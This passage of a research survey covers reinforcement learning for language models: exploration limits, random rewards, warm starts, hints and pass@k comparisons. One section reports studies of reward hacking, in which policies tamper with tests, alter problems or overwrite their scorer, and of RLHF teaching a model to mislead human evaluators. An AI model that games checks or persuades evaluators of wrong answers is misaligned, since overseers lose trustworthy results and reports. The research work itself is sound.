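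Another version accepted any response that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy learned to open with it and otherwise did mostly correct arithmetic. When the word was "python", the policy learned to write code and make up the output, since it could not run the code. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, reports that accuracy in the "python" run ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker.

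Egashira and colleagues then repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases and found that the outcome depended mostly on how often the policy used the phrase at the start and whether responses with the phrase were usually better or worse than average. Common phrases that went with wrong answers ruined the policy, while rare ones usually disappeared because correct answers also earned rewards and displaced them. Rare phrases that went with correct answers could spread with those answers.

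A third version of the checker rejected every answer written in English, which at first included nearly all the correct ones. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, kept answering in English but learned to add repetitive words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. The same reward led to different behaviour in models with different priors.

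Geodesic's *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics* offers a simple explanation of why the starting probabilities matter so much. In the model, a policy can complete a task honestly, exploit a loophole, or fail. The honest method works 80% of the time and so earns 0.8 on average, while the loophole always earns 1. Each update changes a behaviour's score in the network by an amount proportional to

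$$\text{probability} \times (\text{reward} - \text{average reward}).$$

Suppose the honest method earns a reward of 0.8, the loophole earns 1, and everything else earns 0. If the policy starts with a 10% chance of trying the honest method and a 1% chance of using the loophole, the average reward is 0.09. The honest method gets an update of $0.1 \times 0.71 = 0.071$, and the loophole gets $0.01 \times 0.91$, or about 0.009. The honest method therefore grows much faster, although it earns less. Once it dominates, the average reward is close to 0.8, so its advantage is close to zero while the loophole's is still about 0.2. With enough training, the loophole takes over. When the policy learns from small samples, a few lucky early attempts can determine which behaviour grows first.

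A behaviour can spread even if the reward ignores it. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) apply the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average of a trait changes under selection. In the simplest case, a trait becomes more common if responses that have it tend to receive higher rewards than those that do not. Their estimates closely matched the changes they measured in language models trained with GRPO.

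### Random rewards

If training mostly strengthens what a model already does, even a meaningless reward might sometimes help. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with rewards assigned at random. Its score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when it was rewarded for correct answers.

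They attribute the gain to GRPO's limit on how far a token's probability can move in one round, which restricts increases for unlikely tokens but leaves likely ones free to rise. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, so under this limit the likely ones gain overall. This model already tended to reason by writing code without running it, and its answers were better when it did. The share of responses that did this rose from 65% to over 90%. Random rewards often failed to improve Llama 3 and OLMo 2, which had no similarly useful behaviour to amplify.

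*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) disputes this explanation and attributes the gains to test problems that had leaked into Qwen's pretraining text. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1. On a new set of problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The prompt format also lowered Qwen's initial score, so some of the improvement may have come from the model getting used to the format.

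Neither account is settled. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the limit on updates makes a model's outputs more predictable under random rewards, but that greater predictability alone does not improve its answers. They also offer an explanation for gains on problems that had not leaked. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the cause is still unresolved, because the experiments used different prompts, limits and models.

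Clay and colleagues tested whether the effect of random rewards depends on the training prompts. When the training set was 100 mathematics prompts, random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as Shao and colleagues had found. When it was 10,000 prompts from ordinary conversations, the model's MATH score hardly changed and its score on another set of competition problems fell.

OLMo 3 did badly with both sets of prompts. With 10,000 prompts on mathematics, code and following instructions, its outputs suddenly became much more random after about 400 steps, and its scores collapsed on every test. With 100 mathematics prompts, its score on grade-school problems fell from 86% to about 32%, while its general knowledge and ability to follow instructions declined only slightly. Clay and colleagues argue that repeating a few prompts drives a policy towards its most likely answers, which helps only if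 those answers are good. The two sets differed in both size and subject, so we can't tell from this experiment which mattered more.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers trained an OLMo 2 checkpoint on strings of random tokens and decided each reward by coin toss, so neither the questions nor the rewards contained useful information. When the prompt still began with an instruction to solve the mathematics problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, the results were very different. The training could not have taught the model any mathematics, so it must have made existing abilities easier to use.

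These results make ordinary training runs harder to interpret, because an improvement after reinforcement learning may have little to do with the reward. *Spurious Rewards* recommends including random rewards as a control. The results also show how much the prior alone can improve a policy that already has a useful habit, but random rewards carry no information about whether a rare correct answer is better than a common wrong one.

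### Unwanted behaviour that earns reward

Exploration also limits which unwanted behaviours a policy can learn. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the intended task, for instance by tampering with the tests that check a program. A policy can learn to do this only if it sometimes tries it.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied this in the company's own coding environments. According to Golechha, Black and Bloom's *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), MacDiarmid's team first told models about some hacks, either in the prompt or through specially written documents. The models then learned to use the hacks through reinforcement learning, and they also behaved badly in unrelated tests.

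Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with four openly available models. They fine-tuned each model on about 70,000 documents that described the hacks, then trained it on coding tasks where the hacks worked. Both OLMo models learned to cheat, but OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models did not. When the prompt described the hacks and told the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat in most runs. So the GPT-OSS models were able to cheat, and a reminder of the hacks in the prompt was enough for them to learn to do it.

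Training on the documents taught the models how the hacks worked, but mostly didn't make them use the hacks more often unless the researchers mildly encouraged it. Reinforcement learning still made the OLMo models hack frequently, so the behaviour needed only a small starting probability to spread.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) varied the starting point more directly. Its models had to combine given numbers to reach a target, but could also earn the reward by changing the problem or the test. With reinforcement learning alone, two of eight models learned to cheat. The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning to train the other six on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, only 1.2% of which contained cheating, before reinforcement learning. All six still almost never cheated when reinforcement learning began, but two of them, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, went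 on to cheat in most attempts.

The demonstrations also influenced which hack a model used. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen them, tampered with the test, while a smaller model that had discovered cheating on its own changed the problem into one it could solve. In further runs with 2,000 demonstrations, models began cheating earlier when 10% or 20% of the demonstrations contained cheating than when 5% did. Llama 3.1-8B hardly cheated even after the warm start, so a few examples are not always enough.

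Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which policies could overwrite the program that scored them. The policies' first attempts failed and they stopped trying for a while, but they later succeeded, most readily when legitimate solutions rarely earned a reward. A policy is therefore more likely to learn to exploit a loophole when the base model almost never solves the task.

### When people judge the failures

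Human judges can guide a learner even when the intended behaviour is missing, because they can prefer the better of two failures. They may also adjust their standards as the learner improves. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) showed that whether people praise or criticise an action depends on how well the learner currently behaves. A trainer may reward a clumsy first attempt and later criticise the same action, which would help the learner improve in stages. Clay and colleagues had to write such stages into their process reward in advance.

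Language models can also benefit from comparisons between failures. In *Varying Shades of Wrong*, models were up to 20.9% better than chance at telling which of two wrong answers was less wrong. Models trained on these preferences gave answers that were less wrong and sometimes correct.

It is uncertain how much a model can learn from poor responses. *AIR* (2025) compared pairs of responses with similar gaps in quality, and found that training on pairs of good responses led to scores 9.35 points higher than training on pairs of poor ones. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) found only a weak effect of overall quality. With 2,000 pairs of each kind, a Llama model did slightly better after training on poor responses, and a Mistral model after training on good ones. In that experiment, however, both responses in a pair had the same score, so the models could not learn much from either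 kind of pair.

Some projects do not ask judges to choose between very bad responses. The instructions for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public collection of human judgements, let judges answer "neither response is valid" when picking a winner would be pointless. This keeps arbitrary choices out of the data, but it also removes the comparisons that could help a policy that does not yet produce any good responses.

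The other danger is that people reward behaviour that only resembles the goal. A judge comparing two wrong solutions to the AIME problem would reasonably prefer the one that reaches 118, as Clay and colleagues' process reward did. If the policy never writes the correct answer, 117, further comparisons can make the near miss more common, but the judge will never see anything better. A reward model trained on those comparisons might still score 117 higher, but the policy would have to produce it first.

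Experts' preferences can also fail to track safety. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), clinicians chose between medical answers and then rated each answer on several safety criteria. On any one criterion, 39% to 46% of the chosen answers were no safer than the rejected ones, and 19.8% were no safer on any criterion. Many of these could be ties between two safe answers, but a policy trained on such choices would learn mainly from whatever else the clinicians liked.

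Random mistakes by judges are probably less harmful than a consistent preference for the wrong thing. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment with checked answers in which a Qwen model reached 72% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, and 76% when none were. A policy cannot learn to cause random mistakes, but it can learn to exploit a consistent bias if it sometimes produces the kind of response the bias favours. In another experiment they describe, researchers gave an AI judge eight artificial biases. Policies exploited six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two.

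*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that training on an imperfect reward made a model better at persuading human evaluators that its answers were right, even when they were wrong. When the researchers rewarded only correct answers, evaluators' approval of wrong answers rose much less. On the question-answering task, the explanations also became less convincing, and evaluators more often said they were unsure. If a policy rarely finds the right answer, explaining a wrong one more persuasively may be the easiest way to earn a higher reward.

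## Tests of ways to reach rare behaviour

*What Broke & Why* describes a training run that earned zero reward for 156 steps. The base model could not do the task, so every group of attempts contained only failures. The suggested fix is to choose an easier task, raise the difficulty gradually, and check before training that groups contain both successes and failures. Other researchers have kept the hard task and helped the model with demonstrations, hints, or a deliberate search through its own responses. These methods require very different amounts of human work.

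### Demonstrations before reinforcement learning

A supervised warm start can be much smaller than usual. Razin and colleagues tested this on the story questions for which their pretrained model often just continued the text. When they cut the supervised training steps to 40% and the questions with demonstrated answers to 1%, then ran the same reinforcement learning, the final reward on the training questions was 96% of the reward with the full warm start. Reinforcement learning also raised the reward roughly 5 to 18 times as much after a warm start as without one.

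Even the short warm start greatly reduced the number of questions on which all the model's answers earned nearly the same reward. A few demonstrations were probably enough because the model mainly had to learn that the task was to answer the question. Teaching a new skill would presumably require more demonstrations.

The content of the demonstrations matters too. *Tailored Primitive Initialization is the Secret Key to Reinforcement Learning* (Yihang Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used artificial arithmetic problems and puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. Small Llama and Qwen models trained on 8,000 correct solutions written by a program improved little under reinforcement learning, even on arithmetic, where some had started with relatively high accuracy. The researchers think the solutions were too uniform to give the models enough different ways of reasoning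 to explore.

Their method, Tailor, produces more varied demonstrations. The small model first attempts some problems. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, then reads one correct attempt and three wrong ones, and writes instructions for reasoning that would avoid the mistakes. The researchers repeat this until they have 25 sets of instructions, then have the stronger model solve problems while following one set at a time.

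Models trained on 8,000 of these solutions usually did best after reinforcement learning. They outperformed models whose demonstrations used four reasoning habits that earlier researchers had identified, such as checking and backtracking. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, was an exception on some arithmetic problems, perhaps because it could not learn so many patterns. Sets of 25 patterns also worked better than smaller sets for the same number of demonstrations.

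Tailor doesn't require people to write demonstrations, but it does require a stronger model and sometimes a checker. On the arithmetic problems, the stronger model was right only about 25% of the time, so the researchers had to discard its wrong solutions. On a task without a checker, people would have to find and discard them.

### How imitation can rule out useful actions

Demonstrations can also make a policy too narrow. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, illustrate this with a simple policy that learns by counting. In a given situation, plain imitation gives each action $a$ the probability

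$$\pi_{\text{imitate}}(a)=\frac{n_a}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations of that situation and $n_a$ is the number that show action $a$. Suppose there are five possible actions and all 20 demonstrations show the same one. The other four actions get a probability of zero, so the policy never tries them during reinforcement learning. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that, on some tasks, too few demonstrations will exclude an action the policy needs at least half the time. No amount of practice with the imitating policy can then reveal what the best behaviour is.

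Their alternative takes into account how little a few demonstrations reveal about the expert. If every way of behaving was equally likely beforehand, averaging over what the expert might do gives

$$\pi_{\text{posterior}}(a)=\frac{n_a+1}{n+A},$$

where $A$ is the number of possible actions. In the example, the demonstrated action now gets 84% and each of the others gets 4%. After 1,000 identical demonstrations, each of the others would get only 0.1%. The policy therefore varies its behaviour where demonstrations are scarce and copies the expert closely where they are plentiful. Adding the same amount of noise everywhere would also make every action possible, but it would disrupt behaviour that the demonstrations had already settled.

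A robot's movements are continuous, so the researchers could not count them. Instead, they trained a set of networks on resampled copies of the demonstrations. While training the policy, they added more noise to the demonstrated movements where these networks disagreed. On 16 simulated kitchen tasks, this policy initially succeeded 23.5% of the time, and plain imitation 22.2%. The researchers then used 2,000 practice attempts per task to learn which of several sampled movements to choose. This raised the success rate to 63.4% for the new method and 36.3% for plain imitation. A policy trained with the same amount of noise everywhere reached 47.6%.

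The method also worked on a real robot arm with only ten demonstrations of putting corn in a pot. After 100 practice attempts, the arm succeeded in 13 of 20 trials, up from 7. With plain imitation, its successes rose from 3 to 5.

The new policy seems to have helped mainly by offering better movements to choose from, rather than by collecting better practice data. In a simulated lifting task, the researchers had the new policy and a plain imitation policy each propose movements, using practice data that either policy had collected. The new policy succeeded 81% to 83% of the time whichever policy had collected the data. Plain imitation succeeded 68% of the time with its own data and only 29% with data from the new policy.

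Wagenmaker and colleagues did not test the method on language. A language model never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, but supervised training can make a useful token too rare to sample in practice.

### Hints that the model later does without

Many hard problems already have human-written solutions. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) found in *POPE* that training a model to imitate these solutions works poorly, but that showing it their opening lines can help it find the answer. For each hard problem, they added a second version to the training set, with a short opening from a human solution and an instruction to build on it. The model wrote the rest, a program checked the answer, and reinforcement learning made successful attempts more likely. The model was never trained to reproduce the human text.

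The researchers chose problems that a Qwen model with four billion parameters almost never solved, even with up to 128 long attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning eventually produced correct answers to about 6% of them. With hints, the model could solve 10% more of its hard training problems within 16 attempts. Training raised its scores on competition problems from 2025 from 48% to as much as 58% with one attempt, and from 77% to as much as 83% with 16.

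Qu and colleagues offer two reasons why the model could solve those competition problems without hints. First, a guided attempt starts partway through a solution, so the model learns to finish from there, and an unguided attempt that gets close to the same point can then succeed. Second, reasoning models go back over earlier steps, including those in the hint, so guided practice also covers some of the start of the solution. Both explanations assume a model that already follows instructions and checks its work.

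*Off-Context GRPO* (2026) withdraws the help in a different way. It cuts the opening from a reference solution automatically and uses it only to generate attempts. The update then changes the probability of each attempt given the original problem, without the hint. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agentic Policy from Action Guidance*, do the same for agents that search the web. Because the hint made some tokens more likely than they would otherwise have been, their method weights each token $y_t$ by

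$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,\,\text{hint},\,y_{<t})},$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the earlier tokens and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the attempt.

This correction limits how much the model can learn from a strong hint. If the model writes a crucial token with probability 0.5 with the hint but 0.001 without it, the weight is 0.002. The token that most needs strengthening therefore has little effect on the update. The weights stay closer to 1 when the hint changes the model's behaviour less.

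Ji and colleagues therefore give as little help as possible. Their hints are lists of actions, such as search queries and page visits, without reasoning. The agent first attempts each task several times unaided. If every attempt fails, the method searches for the shortest list of actions that lets at least one attempt succeed. Guided and unguided attempts then contribute to the same update.

### Why more attempts may not be enough

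Ji and colleagues argue that sampling more attempts cannot replace this help. Let $\Psi(s)$ be the best chance of success any policy could have from situation $s$, and let $M_t$ be the average of $\Psi$ over the situations the agent reaches at step $t$. The agent's success rate cannot exceed $M_t$ at the final step. If almost every attempt goes wrong at the same few steps, $M_t$ falls sharply at those steps, and the agent is unlikely to recover.

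For example, suppose an answer appears on only one web page and the agent visits that page once in a million attempts. Its success rate is then at most one in a million, however well it reads the page. More attempts would eventually help, so the claim that they cannot is too strong. But each attempt can involve dozens of web requests, which makes a million attempts per success impractical.

To find these gaps, the researchers took attempts guided by a hint and had the agent continue from successive points without it. On hard tasks, all 32 continuations from the early points failed, and continuations began to succeed only after a certain stage. The hint also changed the model's token probabilities most around that stage. The agent apparently needed help with a few decisive actions but could do much of the rest on its own.

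The table gives the percentage of questions that a four-billion-parameter Qwen agent answered correctly in four tests of web search.

| Test | Before training | Reinforcement learning alone | With action hints | Supervised warm start, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 15.5 | 25.2 | 35.9 | 36.9 |
| WebWalkerQA | 3.8 | 12.1 | 39.9 | 32.2 |
| XBench | 14.0 | 18.0 | 37.0 | 17.0 |
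| BrowseComp-ZH | 8.0 | 15.3 | 20.4 | 26.3 |

Action hints did about as well overall as a warm start on demonstrations from a larger agent. Unlike the hints, the warm start lowered scores on tests unrelated to web search. On WebWalkerQA, the method's score fell from 39.9% to 23.8% when hints were not limited to tasks the agent had failed. It fell to 21.8% without the step that transfers learning from guided attempts to the unguided policy.

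Action lists can be easy to collect. People produce them whenever they use a computer, and developers who build a task backwards from a known route already have one. Scores stayed about the same when the researchers added 10% irrelevant actions, but fell on all four tests at 20%.

### Deliberate search

Without demonstrations or hints, a learner has to find better responses among those it can already produce. The simplest method is to make its choices more random, but random changes to single tokens seldom add up to a different approach. Qu and colleagues tried a bonus for less predictable tokens, a looser limit on how fast rare tokens could become more likely, and a reward for success in any of several attempts. None of these made noticeably more hard problems solvable, and the first two often made the output increasingly random until it was useless.

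*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* tests a more selective method, RepExp. It samples a large pool of responses to a question and describes each one by a list of numbers $h$, the average of the model's last-layer activations over the response. It picks one response at random. After that, it repeatedly picks the response with the highest novelty score,

$$h^\top\Big(\lambda I+\sum_j h_jh_j^\top\Big)^{-1}h,$$

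where the $h_j$ describe the responses already picked, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a positive constant. If $\lambda$ is 1 and every $h$ has length 1, a response that points in the same direction as nine earlier picks scores 0.1. A response at right angles to all of them scores 1. SpannerSampling, the theoretical algorithm of Foster and colleagues, uses a similar idea to decide which responses need a judgement.

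RepExp made a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model over 50% more efficient at finding a correct answer, measured by the number of answers checked, on two sets of mathematics problems, a set of programming tasks and a number puzzle. The gains were largest on the hardest questions. With another model, Phi-4, RepExp cut the number of checks needed on the hardest number puzzles to about a third.

The benefit disappeared with weak models. With a Qwen model of half a billion parameters, RepExp could do worse than picking at random, probably because the model's activations poorly reflected which differences mattered. RepExp also stopped helping when the researchers made the sampling much more random, since incoherent responses look novel too.

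RepExp reduces the number of checks but not the amount of computing, because the model still has to generate the whole pool. If the pool contains no correct answer, selection cannot find one. The researchers also tried steering each response towards novelty as the model wrote it, which needs no pool. On 200 of the hardest solvable mathematics problems, steering beat ordinary sampling only with more than about 500 attempts per problem.

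The researchers added the novelty score to the reward during training. A group in which every answer is wrong can still produce an update, although the update favours unusual answers, which are not necessarily better. On problems from the 2024 AIME competition, a seven-billion-parameter model trained this way solved as many problems in 80 attempts as a model trained with ordinary GRPO did in 256. The advantage appeared mainly with many attempts, and the model sometimes did slightly worse with only a few.

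### Easier tasks as a route to harder ones

Another approach is to train on tasks where successes are already common and rely on the skill carrying over to harder ones. Suppose six tasks are ordered by difficulty, and mastering each one raises the success rate on the next to 10%. The learner needs about ten attempts for its first success on each task, or 60 in all. If it attempted the last task directly and had to get through all six stages at 10% each, its first success would take about a million attempts.

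Prakash and Buvanesh found that adding easier tasks to the training set worked where other methods had failed on their star-shaped networks. They made half the training set out of smaller networks that the model could sometimes solve, with five branches of five points each instead of ten branches of ten. With the same algorithm and an outcome reward, the model then learned to solve about 85% of the large networks. A model trained only on the small networks solved about 65% of the large ones, despite never being rewarded on them.

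Other easy networks did not help. When the small networks had only two branches, the model learned to explore two branches and then commit to an answer. When the branches were only two points long, it learned to look up the answer directly and never learned to backtrack. In both cases, it solved the easy half of the training set and none of the hard half.

In mathematics, Qu and colleagues found that adding easier problems to training could limit a model's progress on hard ones. They combined 256 hard problems with 256 that the model solved about 30% of the time. The model improved faster on the hard problems at first, but its performance levelled off lower than when it trained on them alone. Adding problems it solved 60% of the time worked even less well.

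The researchers attribute this to ray interference, a tendency for training to keep improving what already earns rewards at the expense of everything else. In the one-number model of learning from reward, a success rate of 0.3 rises about 44,000 times as fast as one of 0.001. When the problems share weights, the much larger updates from easier problems can also push the policy towards habits that do not suit the hard ones.

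The two results probably differ because small and large networks require the same search procedure, while two mathematics problems may have little in common. In a test with one easy and one hard problem, Qu and colleagues found that a closely related easy problem did less harm than an unrelated one, though it still slowed learning. *Behavior Injection* (Cen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) identifies two conditions for reinforcement learning to work well: an informative success rate, and training examples that strongly affect performance on one another. Choosing tasks by difficulty helps make the success rate informative, but does not ensure that the tasks teach the same skill.

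Both experiments mixed easy and hard tasks instead of presenting them in order. Mixing already produces a rough order, because a group comparison gives no update on tasks that the model always fails or always solves. Presenting easy tasks first would mainly save attempts wasted on tasks the model can't yet solve. The human work is finding easier tasks that need the same skill. A program can generate any number of small networks, but it is much less clear what an easier version of a delicate piece of advice would be.

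### Choosing what people compare

Most of these methods use a checker to tell when the model needs help. A reward model's scores do not show when a whole group of responses has failed, so people would have to report this. A warm start needs no such signal, which may be one reason it became standard in RLHF. Hints could also help the reward model, because human comparisons of guided and unguided responses could give it examples of behaviour that the policy rarely produces alone.

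Deliberate search suits human feedback because a person's judgement is much harder to get than another sample. The RepExp paper suggests using it when feedback has to come from experts. The paper tests the idea on protein design, using a program in place of the laboratory work that a real check would require. A model generated 2,048 sequences for each prompt. Random selection needed 240 checks on average to find a plausible sequence, while RepExp needed 6.7. If an expert took ten minutes over each check, this would reduce the work from about 40 hours to just over one.

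Learning what people prefer is a different task from finding one good response, and the most useful comparisons for it are those that reduce uncertainty about people's preferences. Suppose two reward models fit all the judgements so far and are equally plausible. For one pair of responses, the first model gives response A a 90% chance of winning and the second gives it 10%. One judgement on this pair provides about 0.53 bits of information about which model is right. For another pair, both models predict an even split, so a judgement provides no such information. The average prediction is 50% for both pairs, so choosing the more informative comparison requires measuring how much the models disagree.

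Christiano and colleagues used disagreement between reward models to choose clips and found that it was not always a good guide. One possible reason is that reward models also disagree about strange behaviour that has little to do with the task, much as RepExp rates incoherent text as novel. Comparisons can also become more informative if the policy samples different responses, which is how XPO reduces the number of judgements needed, whereas RepExp only selects from responses the model has already written.

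Rewarding novelty directly would be riskier with a reward model than with a checker, because it would push the policy away from the responses people have judged. The RepExp paper leaves open how to explore without checkable rewards while avoiding reward hacking. If people judged the unusual responses first, the reward model could at least learn from those judgements before the policy trains on its scores.

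### Whether these methods replace the prior

Most of these methods add to the prior and then still depend on it. Demonstrations add to it directly. Hints contain information from someone who has already solved the task, and they work only if the model can use them. RepExp chooses among responses the model already produces, and it helps strong models most. These results support the view that reinforcement learning usually needs another source for behaviour that the policy almost never shows.

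However, the additions can be small. Demonstrating answers to 1% of the story questions helped nearly as much as demonstrating answers to all of them, and a short list of actions was enough to get a web agent past the steps where it failed. Supplying a missing behaviour can therefore be far more efficient than waiting for the policy to find it.

The network experiment is harder to describe as an addition to the prior. Prakash and Buvanesh gave the model easier tasks and a checker, but no solution to a network of any size. The model learned from its own successes to do something it had never done in their tests. The Craftax agent made similar progress from random weights because the game had early achievements it could reach. In both cases, the learner only needed to succeed sometimes at the start, and reward then built the habits that made the next task possible. If only people can judge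 the work, they would have to judge the easier tasks as well as the final one.

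## Measurements of whether trained models exceed their base models

Prakash and Buvanesh's model learned to solve networks that it had never solved before training. To find out how common such gains are, researchers give a model many attempts at each problem before and after reinforcement learning. If the base model solves as many problems as the trained model once it has enough attempts, training has mostly made existing solutions more frequent. If the trained model still solves more, training may have added solutions that the base model lacked.

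On a problem with success rate $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct is $1-(1-p)^k$. A model's pass@k is the average of this chance over all problems. In a hypothetical test, a base model succeeds 20% of the time on half the problems and 1% of the time on the other half. Training raises the first rate to 80% but lowers the second to 0.1%.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
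|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% | 40.1% |
| 16 | 56.0% | 50.8% |
| 256 | 96.2% | 61.3% |

The trained model solves almost four times as many problems as the base model with one attempt at each, but the base model solves far more with 256 attempts. Both models have a nonzero success rate on every problem, and with 10,000 attempts both would solve practically all of them.

In practice, researchers draw $n$ samples per problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and estimate pass@k as

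$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

If 2 of 1,024 samples are correct, the estimated pass@256 for that problem is 44%.

### Evidence for a ceiling

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) published the best-known use of this test in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared four base models (Qwen2.5 at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama at 8 billion) with versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning. The six tests ranged from grade-school problems to the AIME competition. The trained models scored higher when allowed one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds. On the Minerva test, the largest base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. Programming tasks and questions about images gave similar results.

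Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems. The table shows its scores on 821 other problems from the same collection and on MATH-500.

| GRPO steps | Competition, pass@1 | Competition, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
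| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

With more training, the model became more accurate on a single attempt but solved fewer problems when given 256 attempts at each. However, after 150 steps, the trained model still outperformed the base model on MATH-500 at 256 attempts. Models trained with three of the other five algorithms tested matched or slightly exceeded the base model on the competition problems.

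The trained models rarely solved problems that their base models could not. On the 2024 AIME, one base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. The models had no supervised stage before reinforcement learning, so Bansal and colleagues' explanation, which attributes sharpening largely to such stages, cannot account for these mathematics results.

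Yue and colleagues argue that the pretrained prior lets the policy find rewards but also keeps nearly every sampled response close to what the base model would write. Responses that depart from this are usually nonsense and earn no reward, so training discourages them. By contrast, a model trained to imitate a stronger one scored well above its base model at every number of attempts tested.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, counted the problems that models gained and lost through training, using up to 8,192 attempts per problem in mathematics and up to 16,384 on some puzzles. Losses exceeded gains overall for every model they tested. The gap was small for some larger models, such as a 14-billion-parameter version of Phi-4, which gained 16 problems and lost 23.

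ProRL, a 2025 project at NVIDIA, extended reinforcement learning to test whether short training explained why trained models had not exceeded their base models. It kept a KL penalty but periodically reset the reference model so that the policy could keep changing. Its developers concluded that prolonged training expands what a model can solve. Four of them also worked on *The Invisible Leash?*, which tested the second version of the ProRL model on about 3,400 problems and found that it solved 48 that its base model could not, but failed on 175 that the base model could solve.

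In a puzzle about counting animals' legs, the first ProRL model solved 28% of problems in one attempt, compared with 4% for its starting model. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the starting model solved 40% and the ProRL model 30%. In a graph-colouring puzzle, training raised accuracy on a single attempt from 12% to 96%, but both models solved every problem within 2,048 attempts.

### Sharpening a model without training it

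If reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model, sampling differently from the base model should give the same improvement. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested this by raising the probability of each complete response to the fourth power and rescaling. A response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

This differs from the common practice of sharpening one token at a time. Suppose a model gives the two-token answer "ab" a probability of 40%, and "ba" and "bb" 30% each. Sharpening complete answers raises "ab" to 61%. Sharpening the first token alone instead favours "b", which rises from 60% to 84%, because two answers begin with it. Sharpening complete answers therefore favours openings that lead to one very likely continuation.

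Nobody can list every possible response, so Karan and Du approximate this distribution. Their algorithm generates part of a response, picks a random point in it, and regenerates everything after that point. It then keeps or rejects the new version based on the probabilities the base model assigns to the old and new versions. This uses about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, but needs no reward, checker or training.

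The method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 from 49.6% to 74.8%, compared with 78.5% for a version trained with GRPO. It scored 57.3% on a programming test, above the GRPO model's 53.7%, although the GRPO model had trained only on mathematics. Sharpening one token at a time reached 69.0% on MATH-500, which means that much of the improvement didn't require elaborate search.

The result does not hold on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied the same sampling method to Qwen3-4B. On the 2024 AIME, the method scored 9.6%, about the same as ordinary sampling, while reinforcement learning reached 23.1%. Even on MATH-500, it recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning across three models. They limited responses to 8,192 tokens, and the sampler more often failed to reach a final answer on the AIME problems, so it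 might do better with a higher limit.

In one experiment, the base model wrote each response, but the trained model's top-ranked token replaced its own wherever the two differed. This changed only about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the accuracy gain from reinforcement learning on 120 AIME problems. Simple rules could not reproduce the effect, because the right token depended on the context. For example, forcing the base model to write "Wait" at predetermined kinds of places, to imitate how the trained model rechecks its work, lowered its accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%.

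Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, looked for improvements in the network's weights instead of its responses. They added small random changes to every weight of a pretrained model and measured how often the altered model did better on a task. The share of helpful changes grew with model size across models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Most of the helpful changes improved performance on some tasks and reduced it on others.

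This suggests a simple training method. It tries thousands of random changes to the model, keeps the 50 versions that score best on a small training set, and combines their answers by voting. With the same training computation, it matched or beat PPO and GRPO in most tests on models of up to 8 billion parameters. Voting requires 50 times as much computation per answer, and Gan and Isola attribute some of the gains to better formatting.

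The experiment supports the view that a trained model's abilities come mostly from pretraining, since even small random changes to the pretrained weights can improve the model. This effect did not appear in a small untrained network, where random changes barely affected the output. But the method also uses a reward to choose among the altered models, and their success does not show that the original model could have given the same answers.

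### Gains that survive many attempts

Wu and colleagues also found tasks, including one kind of graph colouring, on which ProRL stayed ahead at the largest number of attempts they tried. Of the 48 problems gained, 39 were outside mathematics. According to *AuXSpec* (2026), the original ProRL work claimed that prolonged training expands a model's range most where the starting model is weak, which fits these results.

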